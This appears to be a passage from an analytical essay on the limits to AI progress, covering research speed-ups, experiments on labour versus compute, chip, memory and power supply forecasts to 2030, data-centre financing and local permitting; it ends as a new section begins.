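Other companies may have gained less from AI than Anthropic has. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind's speed-up is much smaller because its models are substantially worse at coding and machine-learning research. The essay adds that DeepMind's staff may use Anthropic's models, which would narrow the gap. A slower pace at DeepMind would therefore be weak evidence that a shortage of experiments is limiting progress, because the company's AI might be less useful for research.

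The same essay estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes only about 1.15 times as fast, which fits the view that writing code was never the main limit. A company could easily miss a change that small in its benchmark scores. AI may also be helping even when the pace of progress looks steady, because progress might otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

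### Experiments that could settle the question

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that expert opinion is too divided to resolve the dispute. In the most direct test, an AI company would give its research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu have said they plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues also propose such a trial but note that it would be expensive, and they suggest two cheaper options. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

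The managers' answers would help show whether labour or compute matters more at present, but they would reveal very little about σ, because doubling one input is too small a change. The next table uses the earlier production function, with equal weights and fixed compute, to show how much faster progress would be with more labour.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
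| 0.71 (US manufacturing) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |

No manager could reliably tell 1.4 from 1.5, but the answers differ widely at a hundred times the labour, and only AI makes an increase of that size practical. A trial with AI agents would therefore be more informative than one with people, and cheaper. It could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, vary experimental compute separately, and score each team by how much it cut the compute needed to train a model to a set level of performance. The earlier test in which agents sped up NanoGPT did not separate the two inputs, because it counted the cost of agents and experiments in one budget.

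In such a trial, the company would need to keep the teams apart, because teams with little compute could otherwise borrow discoveries from teams with more, which was Erdil's objection to the survey of individual researchers. A few weeks might not be long enough for a team to learn to use a hundred times as much labour. The company would also have to test the winning ideas in much larger training runs. Otherwise the trial would show only how well labour replaces small experiments, and the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is about large ones.

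A rougher test may arise by chance if Chinese companies lose access to chips but keep their researchers. Better records would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs and how companies allocate their compute. If those figures separated experiments from final training runs and went back to 2024, they would show whether Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster after AI sped up the company's researchers, as Tadepalli supposes.

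## How fast chips, memory and electricity can be added

Anthropic may not notice a shortage of experiments while its spending on compute quadruples every year. But it can only buy as much compute as chip factories can make and power stations can run, so how long AI companies can keep up this pace depends on how fast both can expand.

### How fast compute is growing

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year on average since 2024, equivalent to doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated the growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

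Both figures are for quarterly sales, and they differ mainly because they start at different dates. The older trend begins in 2022, so it includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

The surge in AI chip production would be hard to repeat because it relied partly on existing factories. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, on the blog Second Thoughts, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could switch some of that capacity to AI much faster than they could build new factories.

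Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had reported no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
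|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 3.3-fold | from 2022 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | from 2024 |
| Compute capacity, in 8-bit calculations | 2.6-fold | one year, published November 2026 |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold | one year, published November 2026 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | from August 2024 |

Capacity for running agents has grown much faster than raw compute because it depends heavily on memory. The 4.6-fold figure uses a new index that also counts memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

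Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, to show why memory matters. Each time the model writes a token, which is a word or part of one, the chips have to read the whole 500-gigabyte model from memory. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to do this. One read can serve hundreds of users, but the rack also has to read a separate record for each user of everything the model has seen so far.

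Agents working on long tasks build up long records, and chips produce tokens more slowly when the input is longer. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's two newest types of chip could together produce about 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only about 500 million if each contained 128,000.

A company whose hardware improved in line with these figures could run 4.6 times as many agents after a year, but do only 2.6 times as many training calculations. If research labour and experiments are complements, this worsens the imbalance, because the supply of artificial researchers grows faster than the supply of experiments. The gap is smaller for experiments with reinforcement learning, in which models generate a lot of text. Not all of the extra capacity will go to research, because Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest demand for tokens is growing about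 tenfold a year.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Chip makers have run short of different components at different times. The table shows the supply of each component and of electricity for US data centres.

| Input | Supply | Recent or planned growth | Time to add more | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 3.2 to 3.5 million a year | no estimate | 20 to 38 months for a new factory | TSMC, about 90 per cent |
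| Advanced packaging | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 1.9-fold in 2025 | about a year to nearly double | mainly TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion in 2025 | 1.9-fold in 2025, by value | shortage likely to last through 2027 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Power for US data centres | about 40 gigawatts in 2024 | 10 to 30 per cent a year | three to five years for new power stations | utilities and plant owners |

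Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, a packaging method that places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, but Epoch AI used trade sources to estimate it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. By the end of 2025 it had nearly doubled again, and the shortage had eased. Manufacturers can therefore expand some kinds of capacity quickly when customers will pay.

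High-bandwidth memory then became the scarcest component. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three suppliers have effectively sold out. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of this memory, about twice as much as the older H200, so each new chip takes a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. The market for this memory nearly doubled in value in 2025, though higher prices may explain some of the increase.

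The memory shortage is a problem for anyone hoping to run vast numbers of AI researchers, because agents need so much memory. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Processor factories need the same machines, so expanding memory production could slow the growth of processor production if ASML can't supply both.

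Wafers have been less of a problem because phones, computers and other products use most of them. The four AI chip designers took about 12 per cent of the leading-edge supply in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other customers. If they doubled their use every year and TSMC added no capacity, they would need nearly all of the supply by 2028. Better chip designs would delay that by getting more computing power from each wafer, but Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

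### Electricity

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

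Developers can build data centres faster than power stations. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that new gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. Recent power stations of more than 3 gigawatts had taken around five years.

A developer can get power sooner by buying it from an existing plant, but other users of the grid may object. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. A site that relies on the grid needs transmission lines and transformers as well as generation, and the local utility largely decides when the site gets them.

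In 2024, utilities were planning for slower growth than AI's. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, planned for data-centre power to grow by 10 to 15 per cent a year. AI could grow much faster because it started from a small share. At the end of 2023, AI data centres had about 3 of the roughly 36 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in North America. As that share rises, AI will depend more on new power stations.

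The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the immediate difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one place on time. Training across several sites would help, because a company could draw on more than one regional grid. Money may be less of an obstacle, since Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run to cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips.

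### From a gigawatt to a training run

The table estimates the largest training run that a 1-gigawatt data centre of H100 chips could support. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, but cooling, networking and other equipment bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,700 watts per chip | 588,000 |
| Maximum speed | 10^15 calculations per second per chip, in 16-bit format | 5.9 × 10^20 per second |
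| Actual speed | 40 per cent utilisation | 2.4 × 10^20 per second |
| Size of the run | 100 days | 2 × 10^27 calculations |

The 40 per cent figure comes from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10^25 calculations on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At full speed, the chips could have done about 10^26 in that time. The power figure is also reasonable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1,500 watts per chip.

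A training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations, which Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030, would need about 100 gigawatts under the assumptions in the table. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that switching to 8-bit calculations would double their speed, and that the run would last three times as long as Llama's. Those changes reduce the requirement to about 6 gigawatts.

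The efficiency gain is the most doubtful part. In Epoch AI's own sales data, Nvidia's B300 provides only about 1.3 times as much computing per watt as the H100, and Google's TPU v7 about 1.7 times as much. These comparisons use the chips' rated power and ignore overhead. If efficiency only doubled by 2030, the same run would need about 11 gigawatts.

### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It estimated the supply of each input in 2030, largely from manufacturers' and utilities' plans, and assumed that one company could use about 10 to 40 per cent of the available power and chips. It then calculated the largest run each input would allow.

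| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, in calculations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between steps that chips can't do in parallel | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. So far, packaging and memory have held back production more than power has, though the study had already named them as the constraints at the time. Its prediction about power could still prove right.

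The chip forecast, which allowed for a training run using the equivalent of 100 million H100s, has held up well. The world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold each year, it will reach nearly 700 million by the start of 2030, and such a run would need about a seventh of it.

Plans for individual sites are also roughly on course. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion data centre would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. With 8-bit calculations, the same 40 per cent utilisation and a run of 216 days, Hyperion could do about 5.5 × 10^28 calculations, over a quarter of the 2030 figure. Two more doublings, at the recent pace of one every seven months, would reach that figure by early 2029, but large construction projects often fall behind schedule.

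Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended existing trends rather than estimating each limit separately. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025, and that the world's installed computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. The latest figure for capacity growth is slightly higher, at 2.6-fold a year.

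Training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of compute indefinitely. *AI in 2030* estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while they were under way, and projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The 2024 study's guess was that the best-supplied US company could devote about 26 per cent of the country's AI capacity to one run. If one company could devote the same share of the world's capacity to a run, and that capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the largest runs would reach that share between the spring of 2029 and early 2031. After that, they could grow no faster than the supply of compute unless one company took a larger share.

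In a white paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The forecast starts with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. After allowing for more efficient chips and longer runs, it has power growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from a little over 100 megawatts in 2025. The paper did not model in detail whether suppliers could provide that much power, so the upper end projects demand without showing that it could be met.

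Epoch AI and EPRI considered more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. Reaching 100 gigawatts from 10 at the beginning of 2026 would require growth of about 1.8-fold a year. That is consistent with recent growth: if compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chips become 26 to 40 per cent more efficient each year, power would have to grow 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year. *AI in 2030* forecast that AI's energy demand would rise only 1.6-fold a year, which looks low.

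### What a slowdown would do

The largest AI developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with 25 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply grew 2.6-fold each year, they would be using about 90 per cent by 2028.

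Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies have their own uses for it, though they rent a good deal of it to AI developers. Unless factories expand the world's supply faster than they do today, the growth in developers' compute will probably have to slow by about 2028.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, or task length. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. Once growth has settled down, the relationship is:

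growth of time horizon = γ · (growth of training compute + r · growth of experimental compute)

All growth rates are logarithmic. Gamma (γ) is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute, and r is the return to research, here to experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take r, about 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill.

If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 4^(0.45 · 1.95), or about 3.4, each year, so it doubles every seven months. METR found the same pace between 2019 and 2025. If compute only doubles each year, its exponential growth rate is half as high, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double, roughly 14 months.

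Whitfill and colleagues tested the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off somewhat at the top, so larger increases in compute may bring smaller gains than the basic model implies.

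One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. It compares the result with a scenario where compute keeps growing at its earlier rate.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a week | 50 per cent | 2 years |
| Tasks that take a person a week, if returns to compute diminish | 50 per cent | 7 years |
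| Tasks that take a person a month | 50 per cent | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Tasks that take a person a month | 80 per cent | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. The difference between two and seven years for week-long tasks comes from a slight bend in data from just two model families, so the exact delays are very uncertain.

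The model's biggest assumption is that only experimental compute improves algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Events at Anthropic suggest that this assumption is too strict. If it held and the two kinds of compute grew together, doubling the pace of progress would require compute to grow about sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Even a 1.4-fold speed-up, METR's lower estimate, would require sevenfold growth, but Anthropic's total spending has kept growing about fourfold. The comparison is rough because METR used benchmark scores rather than time horizons and Anthropic may have moved chips from other uses to experiments.

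Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model, with an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assumed that research staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had, and AI can increase research labour much faster than that.

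The same formula gives how fast labour must grow to offset a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. Effective labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year if labour has two-thirds of the weight in research, and nearly 60-fold if it has one-third. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten times as much time. In the first case, a gain of that size would offset about one year of the slowdown, but labour would have to grow about sevenfold again each year the slowdown continued. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, even repeated gains would eventually stop helping.

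Epoch AI estimates that the cost of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. That is far faster than either case requires, although usage is a poor measure of useful labour. The agents also run on chips, and the supply of compute takes about nine months to double, so usage can't keep growing this fast for long.

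## Whether investors and customers will keep paying for data centres

Engineers may be able to build data centres faster than anyone wants to pay for them. Training a leading AI model cost about $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024, according to Bruegel (2024), a European economic policy institute. The cost grew nearly sixfold a year. At the same pace, a model would cost over $6 billion in 2026 and over $200 billion in 2028.

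No company can increase its revenue that fast for long. If each step in AI progress keeps costing several times as much as the last, developers must eventually spend more than they earn, then more than investors will give them, and finally more than a country will divert from its other spending. The economist Basil Halperin describes the last stage by saying that AI research may "run out of GDP". His paper on it was still forthcoming in September 2026, when Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues summarised its argument that productivity may grow too slowly to support ever larger investment in AI research.

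People who expect a software intelligence explosion can answer this argument, because better algorithms on existing chips need little extra spending. It is harder to answer for anyone who expects progress to keep coming from larger purchases of hardware.

### How soon AI would take 5 or 10 per cent of output

Spending on AI data centres was about 0.8 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, and spending on computing infrastructure of all kinds was about 1.5 per cent, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). The AI figure is partly an inference, because Epoch AI attributes to AI any spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, and some of that spending may have been on ordinary office equipment.

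World spending on data centres can be roughly estimated by starting with the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning what they spend on buildings and equipment that last for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which is about 0.6 per cent of world output of roughly $120 trillion. The total includes Amazon's warehouses but leaves out every other company that builds data centres.

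Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing about 23 per cent. The first rate is the recent trend. The second is roughly what the companies could sustain without outside money. If output grows 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, then:

years = ln(target share / current share) / ln[(1 + growth of spending) / 1.05]

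If spending grows 70 per cent a year, the United States would go from 0.8 to 5 per cent in ln(6.25)/ln(1.62) = 3.8 years.

| Starting share | Target | Years at 70 per cent growth | Years at 23 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 0.8 per cent | 5 per cent | 3.8 | 12 |
| US, 0.8 per cent | 10 per cent | 5.2 | 16 |
| World, 0.6 per cent | 5 per cent | 4.4 | 13 |
| World, 0.6 per cent | 10 per cent | 5.8 | 18 |

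On the recent trend, AI spending would reach 5 per cent of US output by about the end of 2029. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of only 37 per cent. If growth continued at that rate, reaching 5 per cent would take nearly seven years. But forecasts of this spending have been much too low before. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*.

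Earlier booms give some idea of how much spending a country will tolerate, though the historical figures are approximate. British railway construction took around 6 or 7 per cent of national income at its peak in 1847. US telecoms companies invested a little over 1 per cent of output at the height of the internet boom in 2000. NASA's whole budget was about 0.7 per cent of output in 1966, at the peak of the Apollo programme. AI spending has already reached Apollo's share of output and is approaching that of telecoms. On the recent trend, it would match the railways' share in a little over four years.

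AI equipment, however, does not last for generations as railways did. About 65 per cent of what Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends on computing infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The rest goes on data centres with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. A country that spent 5 per cent of its output on AI would have to keep spending heavily just to replace worn-out machines.

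Whether 5 per cent is tolerable depends on how much AI adds to output. Raising spending from 0.8 to 5 per cent of output takes another 4.2 per cent. If AI raised growth by about 1.1 percentage points a year over the 3.8 years, nobody would have to cut other spending. Bruegel reports estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth from 0.5 to 10 per cent a year. At the low end, AI would supply less than half of the extra 4.2 per cent, and households or other industries would have to give up the rest. At the high end, national income would not be the limit for many years.

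### Income, debt and new shares

Companies are likely to have trouble raising the money well before a country runs out of income. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, capital spending by the big cloud companies, including Oracle, exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time in data going back to 2011, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026).

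| 2026, in billions of dollars | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, January to September | 542.9 | 556.9 | −14.0 |
| Alphabet, third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft, third quarter | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

The companies' income could still have paid for about 97 per cent of the building. But much of that income comes from search advertising, online shopping and office software, so customers of older products are helping to pay for AI. Shareholders are helping too, because the five companies cut share buybacks to $13.6 billion in those nine months, from $81.8 billion a year earlier.

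The companies have also been raising outside money. They borrowed $136 billion in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

If the five companies' spending kept growing at 70 per cent a year from its 2026 level, and their cash flow at 23 per cent, spending would exceed cash flow by about $370 billion in 2027 and about $1.05 trillion in 2028. The 2027 shortfall is close to the annual rate at which they have recently been borrowing, and the 2028 shortfall is more than twice as much. Dividends would add to both. Capital markets could therefore become the limit as early as 2028, when AI would still take only about 3 per cent of US output. If spending grew by only 37 per cent in 2027,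 the shortfall that year would be about $130 billion.

The same budget would buy more compute if chip prices fell, and Nvidia has room to lower them. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. More than half of what customers paid was therefore profit. If buyers ran short of money, Nvidia could cut its prices a long way and still cover its costs.

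AI developers depend more on investors than cloud companies do. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On those figures, it spent about twice its revenue.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but that is because the rise in Anthropic's share price increased the value of notes it had issued to investors. By then Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

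Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports. The shares opened 34 per cent above that price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale then bought an extra 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That raised the value of the sale to about $93.5 billion. Investors were still willing to pay for AI in late 2026, but one successful sale is little evidence of whether they would put up ten times as much.

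### Contracts that spread the risk

A data centre takes years to earn back its cost, so the people who pay for one usually want a promise of income first. An AI developer signs a contract to rent computing power for several years. With that contract, a cloud company can order chips and lease buildings, and the owner of the buildings can borrow against the lease. FactSet (2026) lists large leases, debt and share sales as ways cloud companies are now financing their expansion.

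Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas, for example, should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to invest 20 per cent. Other investors put up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. Meta avoids most of the initial cost, and its partners get a tenant with a large income. If AI disappoints, Meta still owes rent until the leases end, and its partners bear the risk that nobody wants the buildings afterwards.

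At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had yet to begin. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the five cloud companies together have promised more than $3 trillion over the coming years. The article is a short machine-written summary, but its figure for Alphabet matches the company's own.

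Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Adding this to the $3 trillion could count the same machines twice, because a cloud company may be buying chips to rent to Anthropic. Cloud companies also count Anthropic's promises as future income. Microsoft alone has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has yet to book.

Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share sale come to about $220 billion, a little over a quarter of the $800 billion it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or further fundraising. The $800 billion would last 20 years at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, but about two and a half years if its spending keeps growing fourfold a year. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more.

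The weak point is the final customers. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to honour long contracts while its customers can leave at any time. The contracts move the risk from one company to another, but they don't make those customers more likely to stay.

### Whether better models can pay for the next ones

Optimists expect each new model to earn enough to pay for its successor. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026.

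Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep this up, because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many new customers. The price of renting a chip, which had historically fallen about 30 per cent a year, rose 30 per cent in four months. He estimated that AI could do for $0.30 a coding task that would cost $30 if a person did it. If he was even roughly right, customers had reason to pay much more than AI companies were charging.

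But fast revenue growth doesn't pay for the next model if costs grow just as fast. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and spent about $21 billion. If both tripled over the next year, its quarterly loss would also triple, to about $33 billion. If revenue tripled each year while costs doubled, OpenAI would lose about $12 billion a quarter after one year but make a profit of about $6 billion a quarter after two.

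The second half of 2026 has been less encouraging. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue had been growing fast enough to triple each year, it would have risen about 20 per cent in that time, to $60 billion. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year before. The two flat months could also mean that customers moved to a competitor, but Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter too, according to Mowshowitz, who expects it to pick up again.

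The cloud companies' AI businesses are growing quickly, but their spending is growing faster. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, while Google's capital spending rose 114 per cent. Amazon expects revenue at its cloud business, AWS, to grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, but capital spending on AWS has just doubled in a year. Some cloud revenue comes from AI developers spending investors' money, so not all of it shows what final customers will pay.

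Profits are a poor guide to whether the spending will pay off, because a company pays for a server at once but counts the cost against profit over several years. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft divide their spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the $730 billion they spend in 2026 will reduce their combined profits by about $90 billion a year. This excludes electricity, staff and any return to investors, and each further year of building adds another such cost. Google Cloud alone now has annualised revenue of over $120 billion, so AI and cloud computing could plausibly pay for one year of building at the 2026 level. To pay for several years of building, with spending much larger each year, revenue would have to keep growing very fast.

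Investors and customers will keep paying for data centres only if businesses find AI worth buying. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. A company that sees no gain may cut its use of AI when budgets get tight. Profit can understate the benefit, though. When all the companies in an industry use AI to cut costs, competition can force them to pass the savings on to their customers. They would then have to keep buying AI to stay competitive, even though none was more profitable.

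Consumer products may take longer to make a profit. Meta says Muse, its personal AI agent, uses a lot of compute, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year so it can become profitable. Better software would then help the income loop as well as the research loop. But the savings don't guarantee more money for chips, because competitors that make similar savings will cut their prices.

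### If investors lost confidence

If investors lost confidence, new share sales and bond issues would stop first, along with any data centre that still needed financing. Developers that spend more than they earn would have to cut back once their reserves ran out. OpenAI would have to halve its costs if its revenue stayed the same. Anthropic could last much longer, although its contracts would limit how much it could save.

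The large cloud companies would be under less immediate pressure. Their operations brought in almost as much cash as they spent on building in 2026, so they could keep building at about the same rate without outside money. Shareholders might object, since they have already given up most of their buybacks. For now, investors care "so much more" about earnings per share than about free cash flow, according to a JPMorgan specialist quoted by Ehsan. That would change if the cost of the new equipment began to reduce earnings.

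Existing chips would keep running if spending on data centres fell. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 with its cooling and networking uses 17 cents of electricity an hour. Todd put the rental price at around $2 an hour, so it could fall by 90 per cent and still cover the electricity. An owner who went bankrupt would probably sell the chips to someone who could run them at a profit, just as railway lines and optical fibres stayed in use after their first investors lost money.

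If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, over 60 per cent of it is less than a year old, so the total would shrink only slowly even if nobody bought replacements. Long contracts would keep some new chips arriving, and builders would probably finish sites that were nearly complete.

A developer short of cash would keep its chips working for paying customers and cut back on experiments, which bring in no immediate revenue. Compute for experiments could therefore fall sharply long before any data centre closed. If research labour is a poor substitute for experiments, this would slow self-improvement more than total compute would suggest.

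The damage could also spread to the cloud companies' income. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks people's wealth in shares has supported US spending more than investment in AI has, and that this support is even more fragile. A fall in share prices would make households spend less, which would reduce the sales and advertising that help pay for data centres.

If that didn't happen and the cloud companies limited their spending to what they earned, that spending would grow 23 per cent a year instead of 70. Compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, assuming the cost of a calculation went back to falling 30 per cent a year. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, this would slow AI progress by a little over a third, or by less if AI researchers can make up for missing chips.

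## Whether communities and governments will permit the data centres

A company with enough money for a data centre still needs permission to build it. It needs land, planning approval, a grid connection and often water for cooling, and someone can refuse or delay each one. A town council can decline to rezone farmland, a utility can postpone the grid connection, and a state agency can withhold an environmental permit.

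One refusal can stop a project, so small risks add up. If a site needs four independent approvals, each with a 90 per cent chance, it has about a 66 per cent chance of getting them all. A developer that pursues two such sites has an 88 per cent chance of getting every approval for at least one. Some of the projects that communities stop may therefore be spares, in which case counting cancellations overstates how much compute is lost.

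### How many projects communities have stopped

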